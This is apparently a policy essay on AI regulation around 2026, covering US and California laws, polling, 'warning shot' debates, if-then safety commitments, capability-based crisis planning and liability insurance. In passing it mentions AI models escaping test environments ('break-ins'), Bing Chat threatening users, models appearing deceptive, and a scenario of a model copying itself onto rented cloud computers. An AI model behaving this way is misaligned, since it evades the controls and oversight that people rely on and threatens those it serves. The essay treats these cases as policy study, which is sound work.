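Cruz and Klobuchar had written the Take It Down Act together, so they knew how to pass an AI law, but this time President Trump was opposed. He called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and argued that restrictions would help China. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several ready proposals but not the political will. Earlier efforts had failed even with less opposition. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion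 over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of it.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for more government oversight, and OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory safety requirements, though it had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of what its models had done, but it also had a commercial reason, since much of the industry had wanted a single federal law that overrode state laws all along.

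*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". One computer scientist who doubted self-policing pointed to the break-ins and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. The accord leaves open whether these steps will later become law, so it could become the basis for regulation or a substitute for it.

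The federal government took its strictest step of the year in June, before the public knew of any of these break-ins, so the disclosures did not prompt it. The White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took them offline because the controls also covered its foreign staff, according to *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?*, AInauten's summary of a *Guardian* column by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

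California did pass two new laws, which Newsom signed in September. Under SB 813, independent organisations will assess the risks of new models, with a deadline of January 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with a deadline of January 2029. The break-ins may have made the bills easier to sign, but legislators wrote them long before.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more sweeping measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would also make existing systems illegal. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

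International steps were modest. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but a week later Trump said he had not wanted to do anything "because we're leading". The two presidents discussed AI again in November, and Trump said some joint guardrails were needed but did not describe them. That month six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported.

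### What the polls show

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before the break-ins. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more in October, up from 60% in December 2025. Majorities of both parties and 62% of frequent AI users agreed.

The importance people gave the subject changed much more. Navigator asked people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

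| Survey | Share choosing AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

The share rose by 4 points in the eight months to August and by 10 points in the next two. The faster rise followed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first disclosure, both in July, but it also followed Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' calls for regulation and the start of an election campaign in which data centres were a major issue. The polls do not show how much each of these contributed.

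Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also suggests that the incidents drew attention to AI more than they changed opinions about it. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. More people feared humans using AI to do harm (52%) than feared AI acting autonomously (33%), though most of the break-ins involved AI acting autonomously.

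These majorities put less pressure on politicians than their size suggests. More than two-thirds of the people who want more regulation did not put AI in their top five issues, and three times as many respondents chose inflation as chose AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better at it. A politician who passed a strong law might therefore gain few votes, just as politicians gained few votes for levees in Healy and Malhotra's study.

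### Whether it will take a disaster

Some people in the industry expect no serious regulation until many people have died. Russell told NDTV that one AI chief executive considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Warner made a milder version of the argument to explain Congress's inaction: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

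The executive's prediction is too strong for Europe, which regulated the most capable models without a disaster. It fits the US better, where Congress has passed no general AI safety law. But Chernobyl is a poor model for what the executive wants, since the treaties that followed it only dealt with what happens after an accident. The remark is also second-hand, and the executive could slow at least one company without waiting for a government.

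Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025) against counting on a disaster to serve as a warning. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. In her hypothetical example, an AI that runs intensive-care machines kills thousands of patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, the public has lost interest.

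In a passage quoted beneath Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen adds that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot comes before anything terrible has happened, so people can dismiss it as a minor bug even if they had promised to worry once they saw one.

The arguments over whether the break-ins showed dangerous models, careless contractors or clever marketing fit this account well. The range of responses does too, since most politicians called for measures that they or others had already proposed. But Elmore was too pessimistic about attribution. The companies confirmed what their models had done, often within weeks. A company may not do the same after an accident that kills many people and exposes it to enormous claims for damages.

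Elmore's practical advice also holds under more optimistic odds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a survivable disaster comes before an unsurvivable one, and a 40% chance that, if it does, it leads to effective rules. Someone who waits for that disaster has only a 20% chance of getting those rules in time. Preparing the public and drafting laws beforehand would raise the 40%, and might lead to effective rules without a disaster.

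Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people could draw the wrong lesson from an AI incident. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into helping make a weapon. The developer could say that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to notice it, and that the answer is a smarter AI. Something similar has happened on a small scale. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, it defended continuing to develop such models by saying that the same abilities were crucial for cyber defence. That may be true, but a company that simply wanted to continue would also say it.

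The events of 2026 only partly support them. Trump's case for moving fast rested on economic growth and competition with China, and he would probably have made it if no model had left its test environment. Many proposals after the break-ins were for restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for the opposite mistake. They cite the invasion of Iraq after 11 September and think prepared politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. By the expected-value test, such a ban could be an overreaction, especially if the incident revealed little about superintelligence.

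Others expect smaller events to be enough because they think the public already cares and only needs to notice. Stefan Torges, replying to Elmore, pointed to the burst of policymaking after ChatGPT, but added that little of it had lasted. In 2026, after a resignation and some break-ins without casualties, AI's priority among voters tripled, the Senate held serious talks, and the companies changed what they asked for. But the commitments the federal government got from the companies remained voluntary.

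It is too early to say that the 2026 incidents have failed to produce a federal law. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass after the spill that prompted it. At that pace, a law prompted by the Hugging Face break-in would pass in December 2027.

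## Ways to act before an AI disaster and avoid overreacting after one

Congress could act quickly after the *Exxon Valdez* spill because draft bills already existed. People who want governments to prepare for advanced AI hope to do similar groundwork before an accident. Their proposals range from hiring engineers to making developers buy insurance, and each addresses a different reason why governments neglect prevention or respond badly. All of them face the objection that nobody can write good rules for a danger nobody has seen yet.

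### Acting on limited evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) applied this dilemma to the risk of losing control of AI. If progress is very fast and AI systems are deceptive, waiting until the danger is clear might leave too little time to prepare. But preparation has costs, and the danger may never materialise.

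Early rules do sometimes fit badly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. California's SB 1047 would have had a similar problem with its $100 million cutoff for training costs. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose main training run apparently cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek's total costs were higher, but the cutoff would still have looked out of date, and changing it would have taken another bill.

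Waiting for more evidence is also risky, and it affects what evidence turns up. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. An unprecedented disaster also has no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation. That history is a reason to ask who is demanding proof about AI, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong.

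Casper and colleagues resolve part of the dilemma by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to document their tests, much like requiring nutrition labels on food. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules, including registering models and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of these aims, and Britain and the United States had each met one.

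Evidence about whether an AI system is dangerous can be worth paying for. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of system is dangerous. Restricting it would cost $10 billion and, if it is dangerous, avert $60 billion of harm. The expected harm averted is $6 billion, which is less than the cost, so restricting the system now would be an overreaction. If a test could show for certain whether the system is dangerous, the government would restrict it only in the one case in ten where doing so yields a net gain of $50 billion. The average gain would be $5 billion, so a $1 billion test would be well worth its cost, provided that the result came in time and the government acted on it.

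### Cheap preparation

Voters rarely notice prevention, and companies fight rules that cost them money. Winter and Bullock therefore look for measures that cost companies almost nothing. Their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later.

- Developers of the most advanced models would report safety tests and security measures to the government. An earlier federal proposal, which the government abandoned after President Trump cancelled Biden's order, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.
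- The law would protect any employee who reports a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 gives its extra protection only to employees who work on catastrophic risks.
- Governments would pay for more technical staff and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American counterpart gets.
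- Legislators would let an agency decide which models count as the most advanced, so that officials could update a cutoff like SB 1047's without a new law.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would repay the cost a thousand times over, given how much is at stake. This goes too far, because a 5% chance of a tiny improvement may be worth very little, and the same argument could justify any AI programme. Most of their suggestions are cheap enough to justify without it.

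Even a cheap measure may not pass, just as the masks weren't replaced. Winter and Bullock say people in Washington have treated a Senate bill to set up federal testing of AI models as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of becoming law. New expertise also may not last. One reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay, thought a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president would make expert staff harder to build up.

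### Safeguards that start when a danger appears

An if-then commitment postpones most of the burden of prevention until a stated danger appears. Under such a commitment, if an AI model can do X, the developer must delay it until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is a model that could guide someone without specialist training through making a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and suggests a threshold of more than a 10% chance of success. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably kept such people from getting that help, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

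People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept such a commitment, because those who expect the danger soon expect the safeguards to take effect soon, and those who think it is far off expect to pay for little more than testing.

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that it built better filters against requests for help with weapons because of its policy, and brought in the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory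 trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. It also concluded that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Tan's model implies that a company in a race has good reason to drop such a commitment. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing for large profits, and that regulation would eventually have to replace them.

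Regulators can't simply enforce the thresholds that companies have already written, because the thresholds don't match. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared those for cyberattacks. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's February policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at all. Anterola and colleagues propose converting all of them into a common measure:

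*harm per year* = *number of attacks* × *chance of success* × *harm per successful attack*

Regulators would calculate this with and without AI, and the difference would be the harm that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues produced rough figures for cyberattacks, though many of the inputs were their own guesses. They found too little evidence to give a figure for biological weapons.

People can also move a threshold as models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause if an AI appeared deceptive. Models have since appeared deceptive or come close to it, and no pause followed. Nobody had made that promise, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it might not have held even if someone had written it down. A law would at least be harder to change than a company's policy.

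### Planning without a forecast

A trigger only helps against a danger that somebody thought of in advance. Governments can instead use capability-based planning, which means working out what they would need to be able to do across many possible crises, without estimating how likely each one is. Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method from defence planning.

1. They chose four kinds of danger: losing control of AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and people using AI to seize power. For each they picked three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. Three such features give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a different scenario to fit each one. The full library has 28 scenarios.
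2. They listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power.
3. For each capability and scenario, they asked whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.
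4. They ranked the capabilities under several rules. One counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing serious harm. Another counts only those in which it would decisively change the outcome.

Getting government institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Getting institutions to work together was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the use of a model. Governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 rated capabilities before a disaster, because they could not improvise them in time. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 at once.

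If a response needs all of 12 capabilities, being fairly good at each is not enough. If each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Raising each to 99% raises that chance to about 89%.

These results are very tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and gave each capability at most two ratings. Because the method leaves out probabilities, every scenario counts equally, however far-fetched, and the results depend heavily on which scenarios are chosen. When the US government drew up a similar list of capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism. The method also only ranks capabilities, so a government would still need the expected-value test to decide how much to spend.

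### The day after

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies focus on preventing accidents and include little about how to work with others when prevention fails. Preparing a joint response benefits everyone, but the companies that prepare bear the cost. They may also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published plan gives them less room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

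Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud computing companies, operators of power grids and other essential services, and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test the plans. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

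Officials can find gaps in their preparation by working through even a single scenario. Mengesha and colleagues describe an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. Naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis would cost very little. According to a Chatham House study cited by Mengesha and colleagues, governments built the networks for handling the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 only after those crises had begun.

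Drafting laws in advance has the best historical support of these ideas, because it helped after both the *Exxon Valdez* and Chernobyl. Exercises have a weaker record, since governments did little about the problems that Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exposed. Each exercise therefore needs someone with a budget and a deadline who is responsible for fixing the problems it reveals.

A plan for the day after an incident should also separate the decision to prepare a power from the decision to use it. Officials failed to separate these decisions with the 1976 swine flu vaccine. A legislature could, for example, draft in advance an order to withdraw a dangerous model, but require evidence about the particular model before an agency can issue the order.

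### Making companies pay for the risk

An AI company may take too little care because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would avert $500 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $100 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

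Insurance could correct this if the law made the company liable and required it to buy cover for the full $100 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, an accurately priced premium would be $1 billion a year, or $500 million with the safety measure. The company would then spend $300 million on the measure to save $500 million in premiums. Bullock cites the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to combine required insurance with strict liability for some harms, which means victims would not have to prove that the company was careless.

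Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how insurers can still reduce harm by inspecting companies, charging careful ones less, making every company pay part of its losses, and funding safety research. Insurers have failed when they undercharged to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects them to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, who can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere as its customers can.

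Trout concludes that a general requirement to buy insurance would work badly. He would prefer to require it only of a few major developers and only for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, they would have a reason to inspect one another, much as the American nuclear industry has inspected its own plants since Three Mile Island. Trout would also stop a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although he says the company did not fund the research.

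The example also shows the limits of insurance. No insurer could pay for a disaster that cost many trillions of dollars, let alone for human extinction, so governments would have to rely on other rules for those risks.

### How the response could go wrong

Even a well-prepared government could overreact. After an AI-assisted biological attack, it might focus on biology and neglect cyberattacks, as American aviation officials focused on bombs before the 2001 hijackings. It might restrict AI that scientists use to design vaccines. It might also ban companies from releasing new models but let them keep training more powerful ones. The public would then lose useful products while the more dangerous work continued, though lower revenue might slow that work.

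Emergency powers can outlast an emergency or serve another purpose. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a president who can quickly stop a dangerous model can use the same power to punish a company for political reasons. They think the US government's dispute with Anthropic over a military contract shows the danger is real. A disaster could also start a race between governments to develop advanced AI. They describe a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will take over the most advanced AI work and spend trillions of dollars on it. Other governments would then have good reason to speed up their own programmes.

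Expiry dates are the most familiar safeguard against overreaction, but the evidence for them is mixed, as the Patriot Act's renewals showed. Legislators have to decide again when a law is due to expire, but they may renew it if they have learned nothing new about it and fear blame for the next attack. An expiry date should work better if someone has to publish evidence on the law's effects before the vote.

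Independent reviewers can supply evidence but can't make anyone use it. Auditors found this when they criticised American airport screening before 2001. Reviewers may also look only for underreaction, as many did after COVID-19. A law could require them to look for overreaction too, and require the government to reply to their findings.

Cost-benefit tests can favour action, as the American government's analysis of the ozone treaty strongly did. Governments can also avoid these tests, as the Department of Homeland Security did when auditors asked it to study container scanning. For AI, the larger problem is that nobody knows the probabilities, but officials can still publish a break-even analysis and let others judge whether the result is plausible. None of these cases is a controlled test of the safeguards, but together they suggest that each safeguard works better when combined with the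 others.

### One trigger in detail

The following rule is an invented example of how a legislature could combine these ideas before any disaster. It uses a threshold like Karnofsky's.

| Part of the rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Early warning | If a model matches specialists on a quick test of weapons-related biology, the developer must pay for an independent laboratory trial |
| Temporary limit | During the trial, for up to 120 days, only users whom the developer has checked may use the model for advanced biology |
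| Threshold | At least 10% of novices using the model complete a harmless stand-in for the hardest steps |
| Action | The limit on users continues, and the developer must protect the model against theft |
| Authority | The head of the national AI testing institute decides within 14 days, and the developer can appeal to a court |
| Review | After six months, an independent panel publishes the costs and benefits |
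| Expiry | The limit ends after 12 months unless a new trial also meets the threshold, and the whole law ends after five years unless legislators renew it |

The early warning addresses the ambiguity Anthropic faced. A quick test can't show that a model is dangerous, so under this rule it leads only to a short, narrow limit and a better test. The institute's head has no power over other models or other uses of this one. Extending the limit requires new evidence as well as political will, so it should be harder for fear alone to keep it in place.

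A larger trial would make errors less likely. With 20 novices, two successes would meet the threshold. If the true success rate were only 5%, this would happen about 26% of the time, and the government would restrict a model that should have passed. If the true rate were 20%, fewer than two novices would succeed about 7% of the time, and a dangerous model would pass. With 100 novices and a threshold of ten successes, these error rates would fall to about 3% and 0.2%. But a larger trial takes longer and may not finish within 120 days. A real trial would also need a comparison group without the model, to show that the model made the difference.

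Suppose the limit costs $2 billion a year, mostly in slower research. At $10 million per life, an attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm, so the limit would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by a fifth of a percentage point. The limit would be much harder to justify for smaller attacks. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 50 people would do about $500 million of harm, so the limit would have to prevent four of them a year to break even. The laws' threshold may work for deciding what companies must report, but it is too low to justify this restriction.

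The rule would also do little good if people could freely download an equally capable model from another country. Karnofsky suggests that companies include an escape clause in their early commitments for a similar situation, when a rival without safeguards is about to overtake them. Legislators could add a clause that ends the limit on users early if the institute finds that the limit no longer prevents much harm.
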